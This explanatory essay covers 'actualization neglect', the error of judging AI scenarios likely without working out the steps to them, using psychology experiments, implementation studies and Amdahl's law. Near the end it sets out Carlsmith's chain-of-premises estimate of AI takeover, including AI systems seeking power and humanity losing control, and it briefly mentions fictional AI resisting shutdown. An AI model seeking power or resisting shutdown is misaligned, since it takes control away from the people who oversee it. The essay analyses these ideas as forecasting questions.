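# Actualization neglect: the missing steps between an imagined AI scenario and a real event

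## What actualization neglect is

Actualization neglect is the error of judging a scenario likely without modelling what would have to happen for it to occur. A scenario here is a described course of events that leads to a stated outcome, such as AI curing most cancers, AI eliminating most office jobs, or a treaty keeping AI development safe. People often get a sense of how likely a scenario is from its description, although nobody has yet worked out the steps between today and the outcome.

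The error is in how someone reaches a judgement, so a person who commits it may still be right if the scenario is likely for reasons they never considered. The name is descriptive and has no established source. Writers have discussed the idea under other names, such as the "if and then" syndrome, thinkism and the appeal to possibility.

The first of these names comes from a paper on the ethics of nanotechnology, *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007). Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, examined a kind of sentence that recurs in debates about human enhancement. It starts with a technology that might one day exist and ends with a consequence that demands attention now, dropping the "if" along the way. For example, it is fair to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts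 that research can bring immortality within a useful time is already complicit in murder, even though no evidence about the treatment has been added. Nordmann's criticism applied to opponents of enhancement as well as its promoters, because someone who argues at length against a future technology has usually accepted that it is coming.

### Five claims that run together

A confident sentence about the future of AI tends to contain five claims:

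1. Someone can conceive of the event.
2. The event is physically possible.
3. A given actor could bring it about.
4. Someone will try.
5. The event will probably happen by a given date.

Each needs its own evidence. Conceiving of an event takes only a description, but showing that it is physically possible takes more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* defines an event as physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of physics, as a train travelling at 150 miles an hour is. A physicist can check that without knowing who might build the train or why. The laws of nature also permit many things that nobody knows how to make. Nordmann complains that promises about nanotechnology slide from physical possibility to technical possibility, meaning what humans can actually build.

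Whether a particular actor could bring the event about depends on tools, money, materials and permission. People use "could" and "cannot" for all of these, which hides the differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten uses of "cannot", each true for a different reason. You cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. You cannot leave the palace, because the doors are locked. You cannot deduct your holidays from your taxes, because the law forbids it. It would take engineers to shorten the flight, a key to open the palace and a legislature to change the tax rules. Similarly, someone who says that an AI could run a factory may mean that physics allows it, that present robots are good enough, or that some owner would hand over the controls. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support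 the others.

Being able to cause an outcome also doesn't mean anyone will try, which depends on motives and budgets. A drug company may shelve a promising compound because too few patients would buy it. Some outcomes, such as accidents and market crashes, can happen without anyone intending them. Assessing these means checking whether the conditions that produce them will arise.

Predicting when something will happen requires evidence about the speed of progress, but a trend line can take the place of an argument. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, devices that let paralysed patients spell out words on a screen by concentrating. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, a few years later. At a similar rate of progress, according to the minutes, communication might approach the speed of natural speech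 by 2020. This extrapolation gave a date without identifying what would have to be invented by then. Nordmann objected that spelling by concentration and conveying thoughts as fast as speech are different tasks, so progress on the first was not a trend toward the second.

### The appeal to possibility

The simplest form of actualization neglect is to reason that something will happen because it can. *Appeal to Possibility*, an entry in the web catalogue Logically Fallacious, gives two versions of this error. One concludes that X is true because it is possible, and the other that X is probably true because it is possible. Its example is a student with poor grades who applies only to Harvard because nobody can tell her that admission is impossible.

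Both versions fail because most claims about the future are contingent, which, as Fallacy Files' *Fallacy of Modal Logic* explains, means they are possibly true and also possibly false. For example, it is possible that an AI-designed drug will cure a certain disease by 2035, and also possible that none will. If "it can happen" implied "it will happen", the cure would both arrive and not arrive. If it implied only "it will probably happen", the cure and its absence would each have a probability above one half, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to one.

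The reverse inference is much safer, because whatever has happened must have been possible. Dohrn (2023), in *Ab Esse ad Posse Non Valet Consequentia*, describes this principle as almost universally accepted but argues for some limits on it.

Bare possibilities can still matter to decisions, since a remote chance of an enormous harm may be worth preparing for. But judging whether it is means weighing the harm by its probability, which requires at least a rough estimate of that probability. We can't get one just from the fact that nobody can rule the harm out.

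### A drug that an AI designs

Take the sentence "an AI designs a drug, so patients recover". It mentions two events, and the word "so" covers everything between them.

A chemist has to make the molecule. Laboratory tests have to show that it acts on its intended target, that the target matters in the disease, and that an effective dose isn't toxic. A company or public funder has to pay for trials in people, regulators and ethics boards have to allow them, volunteers have to enrol, and the trials have to show a benefit. The regulator then has to approve the drug, a factory has to make it to a consistent quality, and an insurer or health service has to accept the price. Doctors have to learn when to prescribe it, and patients have to get a diagnosis, obtain the drug and keep taking it.

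Designing the molecule is a capability, something an AI system can do in a test or under stated conditions, while recovery is a result in the world. Five terms help describe the gap between them.

A step is an event that must happen on a given route before the outcome can, such as enrolling the volunteers. A route is one sequence of steps, and an outcome may have several routes. For example, an AI system might instead find that a drug already sold for another illness works for this one, in which case much of the safety testing would already be done. If a step fails, the outcome can't happen by that route, but it may still happen by another.

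A dependency is a step's reliance on something else, such as an earlier step, a material, a permission or another person's choice. Friction is whatever makes a step slower, more expensive or less reliable in practice than in the plan, such as a hospital recruiting fewer volunteers than it promised. A bottleneck is the step that limits the speed or size of the whole process, however fast the other steps become. If a trial has to run for years to find out whether patients live longer, designing the drug in an afternoon instead of a year barely changes when patients recover.

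In his Technium essay *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly places the bottleneck in biology. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that greater intelligence can solve problems on its own. Kelly argues that no amount of reading will reveal how a cell ages, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Someone has to run experiments on living things, which take days, months or years because nobody can speed up the cell's metabolism. As an example of a dependency, he says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

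This argument is convincing where progress depends on measurements nobody has made, but less so where the data already exist and nobody has seen what follows from them. Kelly does not try to show how much of medicine falls into each category. He does accept that a very capable AI would speed up science.

Some dependencies lie outside the laboratory. *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (2024) uses the history of atomic technology to argue that the effects of a new technology depend heavily on when and where it emerges. On that view, a forecast about AI needs two scenarios, one for the technology and one for the society that receives it. The drug, for example, needs working hospitals and someone to pay for treatment.

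### Fearful scenarios and policy plans

The same gap occurs in fearful scenarios and in policy plans. "AI can do office work, so the economy collapses" leaves out whether employers decide to replace their staff, how quickly they do so and how governments respond. "Governments sign a treaty, so dangerous AI development stops" leaves out ratification, inspection and what countries outside the treaty do.

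In early 2026 Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an economic scenario about rapid disruption by AI. *The 99th percentile illusion in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it speculative but persuasive and notes that it drew millions of views and coincided with real market reactions. Actualization neglect begins when a reader treats such a scenario as a forecast because it is vivid. Writing one is not in itself a mistake, since working through a "what if" doesn't commit anyone to a probability, and a long scenario may spell out more steps than its critics do.

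The 2024 Paris Olympics provide an example of a policy plan that overlooked a necessary step. Sheedy reports in *The Consequences People Don’t See Coming (But Probably Should)* that the organizers left central air conditioning out of the athletes' housing and chose a low-energy cooling system to protect the environment. National teams undercut that purpose by bringing their own air conditioners. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University classify the case as "consequence neglect", a related error that concerns what an action causes. Actualization neglect concerns what must happen before an outcome can occur, but the two errors are nearly the same in this case because the plan's goal depended on the teams' cooperation.

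### Fiction as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, coined the term "generalizing from fictional evidence" for drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that someone invented and selected for a story. He introduced it in a 2003 talk and later wrote an essay about it, according to *Generalization from fictional evidence*, a LessWrong reference page. Many people first encounter an AI scenario in a film, and Yudkowsky noticed that people use films like historical cases, though he did not accuse anyone of believing them. For example, when a very smart AI is mentioned, someone asks whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if recalling a real war.

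His objection has to do with how stories work. An author cannot write that the hero carries a sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. The author has to pick one, so the plot follows a single path through the future and fixes hundreds of details. A short label such as *The Matrix* then makes all those details look like a single assumption.

Yudkowsky measures the problem in bits of evidence, each of which halves the possibilities still open. If a scenario is so specific that picking it out takes 100 bits, the first 98 narrow the possibilities to four, and the last two settle the matter. Nearly all of the evidence is needed just to reach those four. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped the first 98 bits and is arguing about the last two.

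Fiction can still be useful for explaining an idea. *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions that many people in the field dislike comparisons with *The Terminator*. It adds that others see the film as illustrating a real concern about systems that pursue goals, because its AI fights back when humans try to disable it. The post recommends taking such comparisons as illustrations. The film is not evidence about whether an actual system would resist shutdown.

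### The opposite error

People may also dismiss a scenario because it resembles science fiction. The opposite of actualization neglect is rejecting a scenario because its steps are hard to picture or because nobody has spelled them out. *We're already living in a sci-fi world* describes a closely related habit, the "implausibility heuristic", in which people judge how unlikely a situation is by how much it differs from the present. The heuristic has some merit, according to the essay, because a very different world usually requires many changes or a few radical ones. But it fails in some cases, and people who rely on it can't tell which. Failing to imagine a route to a scenario is weak evidence against it if one hasn't looked hard, and treating that failure as proof is an argument from incredulity.

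Kelly's essay errs in this direction. He is right that experiments take calendar time, but he concludes that readers can relax because the predicted burst of progress will keep being postponed. Slow experiments are a reason to expect delay, but we can't infer from them how long the delay will be or how many experiments a better experimenter could do without.

Nordmann similarly criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, and that the alternative therefore deserves consideration. Nordmann treats this as a leap from uncertainty to equal odds and calls the imagined future incredible. Bostrom's conclusion was weaker, since a possibility can deserve consideration without being likely. Nordmann also doesn't name a step on the way to such machines that would fail. Nearly twenty years later,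 human-level AI by 2050 is an ordinary subject of forecasting.

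## Why imagining an event makes it seem likely

In the weeks before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. The students who imagined a Carter victory then gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) also reports a second experiment, in which 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious postseason game. But they didn't predict a better win-loss record, so the effect was inconsistent even within one experiment.

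Carroll also asked some of the students to explain how the imagined outcome came about. Earlier researchers had found that explaining an event makes it seem more likely, and they thought this was because people invent causes for it. In Carroll's experiments, though, students who explained the outcome gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it. He attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. The habit often works because common events are easy to recall, but imagining a Carter victory makes it easier to picture without making it more likely.

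Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) tested whether imagination also changes behaviour. An experimenter went door to door and either described the benefits of cable television or asked homeowners to imagine enjoying them. Two to six weeks later, 65.8% of those who had imagined the service accepted a free week of it, against 41.5% of those who had heard about it. The subscription rates were 47.4% and 19.5%. These percentages are consistent with groups of about 40 people, so the gap in subscriptions is roughly ten households.

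This is weaker evidence about forecasting than it appears, because subscribing was the homeowner's own choice and imagining the service may just have made it more attractive. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked whether cable television would become popular in general. Someone who imagines using an AI assistant every day may become more eager to buy one without changing their view of how many other people will.

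### When an event is hard to imagine

Difficulty picturing an event might also lower people's estimates of how likely it is. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985) by telling students that a made-up disease was spreading on campus. Some students read that it caused low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches. Others read about symptoms that are much harder to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system.

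Imagining the familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease. Students who tried to imagine the obscure symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read about those symptoms. They seem to have taken their difficulty in picturing the disease as a sign that they wouldn't get it.

The experiment is therefore relevant to both actualization neglect and its opposite. A robot army is easy to picture because we have seen many in films. It is harder to picture a government gradually losing control of its own administration through thousands of small decisions to let software handle a case. We can't infer which is more likely from how easily we picture them.

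According to Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023), people believe more strongly that an imagined event will happen to them when it fits what they know about their own lives. Ease of imagining, vivid imagery and familiarity are also associated with stronger belief. These are correlations, and some of the influence probably runs the other way, since likely events tend to be familiar and easy to picture. Experimenters have also found that imagining an event repeatedly strengthens the effect. This matters for AI scenarios because people who follow the subject repeatedly encounter the same few.

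Part of the effect may come from the act of imagining rather than from the content of the imagined event. In *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their personal goals before and after various mental tasks. Among participants with many symptoms of depression, imagining future events made the goals seem more controllable, even when the events had nothing to do with the goals. This is indirect evidence, because controllability isn't the same as likelihood.

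### Details that make a forecast more convincing

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. People who judge otherwise commit the conjunction fallacy. In experiments that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983, one group of professional forecasters put the chance that the United States would break off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union in the following year at about 1% on average. Another group put the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would break off relations at about 4% on average.

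The second forecast requires everything in the first, plus an invasion. It probably seemed more likely because the invasion gives the United States a reason to act. Adding a cause often makes forecasts about AI seem more plausible too. "Governments ban a class of AI systems" may sound unlikely until someone adds "after an AI system shuts down a national power grid", although the ban could also happen for many other reasons.

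However, no forecaster in that experiment contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version. The people who read about an invasion may have learned of a way relations could break down that the others hadn't considered. If so, the 1% average may be too low, since it should have included a break in relations for any reason. The experiment shows that at least one of the two averages is wrong, but not which one.

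The error can also occur when people see both statements together. In 1980, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to rank possible results for the tennis player Björn Borg if he reached the next Wimbledon final. On average, the participants ranked "lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "lose the first set". Borg was a dominant player, so a comeback fitted his reputation. The researchers checked that the participants understood which sequences of sets matched each description.

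Medical training did little to prevent this error. Physicians judged that a patient was more likely to have a common symptom together with a rare one than to have the rare one at all. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, notes that when asked, 60 of 62 physicians denied having taken the rare symptom to mean that the patient had no others. When the researchers confronted another 24 physicians with their answers, most were surprised and dismayed.

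### The dispute over wording

The best-known example of the fallacy concerns Linda, a fictional 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. About 85% of participants said she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig objected that the question is misleading. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean "plausible" or "supported by evidence", and a reader may reasonably assume that the details about Linda are there for a purpose. When researchers instead asked how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, the error rate fell to around 20%. Counting people makes it obvious that the second group is part of the first. However, when Tversky and Kahneman used the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the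 feminist movement", 57% still gave the wrong answer.

Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to run experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, call this an adversarial collaboration and offer a protocol for settling other disputes the same way. Chandrashekar, Cheng, Fong and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias, when it occurs*, repeated the work in a preregistered study with 1,032 participants. The effect appeared for Linda, and the team found no sign that ambiguous wording caused it, but it didn't appear for a second fictional person, James. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

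Paying people for correct answers slightly reduces the conjunction fallacy. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 3,276 participants, found that the odds of a correct answer were 1.4 times higher with payment than without. Larger payments did not help more than small ones.

Extra detail doesn't always mislead people, and the wording of a question can make a large difference. But the effect has appeared among experts and with money at stake, so it is hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding of the Linda question. The frequency wording can also be used for one-off events. Someone who finds a long AI scenario convincing can ask in how many of 100 possible futures its outcome occurs, and then in how many of those futures it occurs by the route the scenario describes.

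### Listing the routes to an outcome

Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such judgments in 1994, which they called support theory. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The probability that someone gives to A rather than B is

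P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for each. Breaking a description into its parts usually increases its total support, because each part brings to mind evidence that the general description did not.

Suppose a reader assigns a support of 2 to "AI causes a major accident by 2035" and a support of 8 to "AI causes no such accident". The reader's probability for an accident is 2/10, or 20%. If the reader instead considers accidents in power grids, in hospitals, in financial markets and anywhere else separately, and assigns each a support of 1, the total support for an accident is 4. The probability rises to 4/12, or 33%, even though the reader has learned nothing new about power grids or hospitals.

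In one of their studies, Tversky and Koehler asked 120 Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. One group put the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58% on average. When another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of over 90%. But listing the unnatural causes also raised that total, from 32% to 53%, when the true figure was below 10%. Listing causes can therefore improve an estimate that was too low or worsen one that was already too high.

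Political experts are susceptible too. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected experts' forecasts for about two decades, reported a set of scenario exercises in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Specialists considered different futures for a country such as Canada, including ways Quebec might leave. The exercise, which was meant to open their minds, raised their estimates for so many outcomes that the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one.

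Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes were generally better forecasters, but the scenarios inflated their estimates more because they were willing to take each story seriously. Hedgehogs tended to reject stories that conflicted with their theory. A group that prides itself on considering every AI scenario may therefore need to check that its probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes don't sum to more than 100%.

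Listing the routes to an outcome doesn't always make it seem more likely. Sloman and colleagues showed in 2004 that breaking a category into unusual examples can lower its judged probability, much as the obscure symptoms did in the disease experiment. People also tend to judge an outcome less likely when they learn the probability of each route to it, perhaps because the individual numbers are all small. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and traced much of this effect to a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers. They suspected that these people had misread or mishandled the probabilities, for example by failing to add them up.

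### Listing the parts of a task

People usually underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross reported in 1994 that 37 students writing a thesis expected to finish in 34 days on average and took 55. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Even when asked how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, the students answered 49 days on average. Breaking a project into parts tends to make people more cautious.

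The usual explanation is that people plan by imagining the work from start to finish. They picture themselves reading, writing and handing in the thesis, but leave out problems such as a broken computer or a supervisor on holiday. Such a plan is a small scenario, and its author finds it convincing because nothing in it goes wrong.

Justin Kruger and Matt Evans tested a simple remedy in 2004. They asked some participants to list the parts of a task before estimating how long it would take. The tasks included holiday shopping, getting ready for a date and formatting a document. People who made the list gave longer estimates, especially for tasks with many parts. The list also made estimates more accurate for document formatting, where the researchers could compare them with actual times.

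This result and the effect that support theory describes have the same cause. Naming the parts of something makes people notice what they had overlooked. Listing different ways an event could happen makes it seem more likely, while listing the tasks someone must finish first makes it seem further away, and so less likely to happen by a given date.

An enthusiast who claims that AI tutors will replace most schoolteachers by 2040 might mention teacher shortages, falling software prices and parents who move their children to online schools. Each of these could lead to the outcome, so each makes the claim sound more plausible. A sceptic might mention employment contracts, exam rules and the need for an adult to look after young children during the working day, and the same claim starts to sound absurd. Both lists could be accurate. Someone who has seen only one has learned something about schools,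 but how much their estimate changes, and in which direction, also depends on which list they saw.

How the steps on a single route are presented also affects how likely the outcome seems. Telling them as a story, in which each event seems to cause the next, invites the conjunction fallacy, but a list of tasks that somebody has to complete draws attention to how much has to go right. Either way, the reader still has to combine the steps' probabilities to estimate how likely the whole route is.

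### Feeling that one understands how something works

People often fail to notice when a scenario skips a step, partly because they overestimate how well they understand the things involved. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked participants to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Participants then wrote full explanations of how some of them worked and rated themselves again. The ratings fell because people discovered that they knew what the parts did but not how.

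Rozenblit and Keil found much less overconfidence about facts, procedures and the plots of films. Most people can tell whether they remember a plot. This suggests that someone reading a scenario can correctly feel that they have followed the story, then wrongly assume that they also understand the mechanism. For example, a reader can retell a story in which an AI takes over a company's supply chain without knowing how the company places an order.

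Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman applied the method to politics in 2013. They asked Americans about policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits. After explaining step by step how a policy would produce its effects, participants rated their understanding lower and took less extreme positions. Listing reasons for supporting or opposing the policy did not moderate positions in the same way. Reasons can come from values or hearsay, so people can list them without finding a gap in their knowledge.

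Only half of that result has held up well. Crawford and Ruscio published three preregistered replications in 2021, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. Asking someone to explain how an AI scenario would happen is therefore a reasonable way to expose missing steps, but it may not change how likely they think the scenario is. The experiments also don't show that the lower confidence is more accurate, and a scenario can be likely even if the person defending it explains it badly.

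### Fictional scenarios in security policy

Governments commission fictional scenarios to anticipate how AI will change conflict, a practice Montgomery and Nelson (2020) examine in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a paper for the Brookings Institution. They trace its popularity partly to the attacks of September 11, 2001. American agencies had received warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but did not act because they found the plot highly unlikely. The official inquiry called this a failure of imagination.

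One response is "possibilistic" thinking, a term from the sociologist Lee Clarke. Planners stop estimating how likely an event is and concentrate on what it would do. Montgomery and Nelson accept that this can be useful. In 2001, an exercise called Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack on the United States and showed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients, which was worth knowing regardless of how likely such an attack was.

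They object that a planner who has agreed not to estimate a scenario's likelihood still forms an impression of it, and that the scenario seems more likely the more vivid details it has. Fear adds to the problem by leading people to treat a vulnerability as a probable attack. An agency may also come to see a threat as more likely simply because it commissioned a scenario about it.

Overestimating the likelihood of imagined events can do practical harm. In 1960, about 90% of the nuclear war scenarios produced by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was an unlikely way for a war to begin. Preparing for a surprise attack meant keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice, which raised the risk of an accidental launch. President Bill Clinton increased spending on biological defence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel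 with a biologically implausible premise.

Most of this argument applies laboratory findings and historical anecdotes to policymakers, and Montgomery and Nelson did not measure whether AI scenarios changed any official's estimates. Clinton's decision may also have been good, since a country can need better biological defences even if a novel gets the reasons wrong.

Montgomery and Nelson recommend commissioning several scenarios, including dull ones, and involving people who know the technology. They also want each scenario to be a "minimal rewrite" of the future, which avoids heroic assumptions about technology and about how well organizations will adopt it. For example, a scenario in which an army introduces a new AI system should allow time for procurement and testing. This is good advice about obstacles to adoption, but they also count it as a heroic assumption to rely on machine-learning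 methods that don't yet exist. A planner who followed that rule strictly would never consider a future in which researchers invent a new method.

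## How the probabilities and delays of steps combine

The chance that a route succeeds is the product of the chances of its steps, provided that the estimate for each step assumes all the earlier ones have happened. An estimate of that kind is a conditional probability, and the formula is known as the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Suppose an AI-designed drug has a 60% chance of proving safe in people, a 30% chance of helping patients if it is safe, and a 90% chance of approval if it is safe and helps. The chance of an approved drug is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 16%. The product can never be higher than its lowest factor, which people overlook when they commit the conjunction fallacy. A route made of plausible steps may therefore still be improbable.

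The word "given" makes a large difference. Suppose 20 hospitals use the same AI model to read scans, and there is a 10% chance that the model has a defect that makes it fail everywhere. The chance that it works in all 20 hospitals is 90%, because if it works in one, it doesn't have the defect and will work in the other 19 too. Multiplying 90% by itself 20 times gives the wrong answer, 12%.

### Seventy agreements in Oakland

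The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky applied this kind of multiplication to government in their 1973 book *Implementation*. They studied the US Economic Development Administration's attempt to create permanent jobs for minority residents of Oakland, California. According to *The EDA in Oakland*, the plan was to build a hangar and a terminal, then lease the terminal to a company that would expand and hire minority workers. The government had set aside the money, local leaders seemed supportive, and there was little open conflict, but several years later almost nothing had happened in practice.

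Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements that the programme needed. If the agreements were independent and each had a 99% chance, the chance of getting all 70 would be about 0.49. At 95% each it would be about 0.03, and at 90% about 0.0006. The book's table gives 0.00395 for the 95% case, about one-seventh of the correct value, though its figures for 90% and 99% are roughly right.

The calculation shows how a project can fail although nobody opposes it. However, it also implies that large government programmes should almost never work, and many do. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) re-examined this paradox and found no empirical basis for the probabilities. This is a serious problem because nobody had measured how often officials in Oakland agreed, and a drop from 99% to 95% cuts the programme's chances from about even to 1 in 36.

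Elinor Bowen had replied differently in 1982, arguing that people who fail to get an agreement can try again. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance, two attempts give 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%. The chance of getting all 70 agreements then rises to about 49%. Bowen also recommended negotiating several agreements as a package, using early agreements to encourage later ones, and cutting a policy down so that fewer people have to approve it. If the 70 agreements were negotiated as ten packages, each with a 90% chance, the programme would have about a 35% chance of success.

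But second attempts are often not independent of the first. An official who refused because the budget was spent will probably refuse again next month. If a repeated request succeeds only half the time, each agreement has a 95% chance and the programme's probability is back to about 0.03.

The agreements may also have a common cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agencies work well together, in which case each agreement has a 99% chance, and a 50% chance that they don't, in which case each has an 81% chance. The average is still 90%, but the chance of getting all 70 agreements is about 25%, roughly 400 times what it would be if each agreement independently had a 90% chance.

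The chain rule gives the same 25% if the planner updates after each agreement. After ten agreements, the agencies are probably the cooperative kind, so the chance of the eleventh is about 97%. Alexander concluded that the original model fits only one special case of how programmes are carried out, and that success may require organizations to depend on one another.

### When an outcome has several routes

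An outcome with several routes needs only one of them to succeed. If the routes are independent and have chances p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If five companies are trying to run lorries without drivers, and each has an independent 10% chance of succeeding by 2035, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A forecast based on only one of the companies would be far too pessimistic.

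Now suppose that all five companies need the same change in the law, which has a 20% chance of happening, and that if it happens, each company independently has a 50% chance of success. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 19%, and adding more companies could never raise it above 20%. We therefore can't tell how likely an outcome is just by counting the routes to it and estimating the probability of each. Five routes at 10% each can give anything from 10%, if they all succeed or fail together, to 50%, if no two can succeed at once.

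Long lists of routes to an outcome can mislead even when the sum is correct. The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, by the user TFD, considers an outcome that can happen in many mutually exclusive ways. A small overestimate of each way adds up to a large overestimate of the total. For example, if each of 20 ways has a true chance of 1%, the total is 20%, but someone who gives each way 3% will arrive at 60%. Because 3% looks modest, readers may not notice the mistake. TFD adds that people rarely write out the sum and instead call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several things would be enough, which hides the overestimate.

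### How delays add up

Most forecasts about AI come with a date, so it matters how long the steps take as well as whether they happen. The durations add up if the steps have to follow one another, but if they can all run at the same time, the whole process takes as long as the slowest step.

Suppose a route has ten consecutive steps that are all certain to happen eventually. Each step takes a year on average, but the time varies widely because the chance of finishing is the same each day, however long the step has already taken. The chance of completing the route is about 3% within five years, 54% within ten and 93% within fifteen. Two people who agree on every step can therefore seem to disagree completely if one is thinking five years ahead and the other fifteen.

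Speeding up some of the steps helps less than people tend to expect. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only those parts of a program that can run in parallel. Amdahl's law, as engineers now call it, is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the original time that goes to the faster part and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

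If a drug needs ten years of work and AI can do eight of those years' work 100 times faster, those eight years shrink to about a month. The other two years remain, so the whole process takes 2.08 years, which is only 4.8 times faster than before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the process would be only five times faster, because it would still take two years.

The arithmetic is reliable, but it gives a good forecast only if the slow part stays the same. Once the trial is the bottleneck, everyone has a reason to shorten it. If doctors found an early sign of recovery that let them halve the trial to one year, the process would be more than nine times faster than the original. But faster design might also produce so many candidate drugs that they have to wait for the same hospitals. If the slow part grew to three years, the process would be only about 3.2 times faster than the original.

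Economists describe whole economies in a similar way. Charles Jones and his co-authors call tasks "weak links" when doing more of one can't easily make up for doing less of another. A restaurant with unlimited flour still needs cooks. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily tasks can replace one another, and weak links have an elasticity below one. If it is one half, the standard formula for output becomes Amdahl's law, with shares of spending in place of shares of time. In that case, if AI made tasks that account for 2% of spending infinitely productive, output would rise by only about 2%.

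Jones and Christopher Tonetti recently built a model on this basis and fitted it to the history of automation in the United States. In the model, machines take over more and more tasks, including research, but economic growth accelerates only slowly. Output is only about 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19% higher in 2060. People still do some tasks, and because their productivity improves slowly, those tasks limit the gains from automating the rest.

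The result is a good reason to doubt that a breakthrough in one kind of work will transform the economy within a few years. It is weaker evidence about a much broader form of AI, because it depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti estimated from past automation. The limit in Amdahl's law also rises steeply as the automated share of the work approaches 100%. When 80% of the work has become instant, the whole process can be at most five times faster, but at 99% it can be up to 100 times faster. An economy could therefore change little until most of its work is automated, and then change a great deal.

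### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the chain rule to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, for example by killing everyone. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and he gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones hold.

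| Premise | Chance given the earlier ones | Chance that all so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that behave as intended than ones that only seem attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the faulty systems seek power over people and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
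| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Small changes to the premises are enough to double it. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the result to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to below 2%. Few people can tell whether their confidence in such a premise is 40% or 50%. The estimates Carlsmith published from reviewers who had worked through the same argument ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%.

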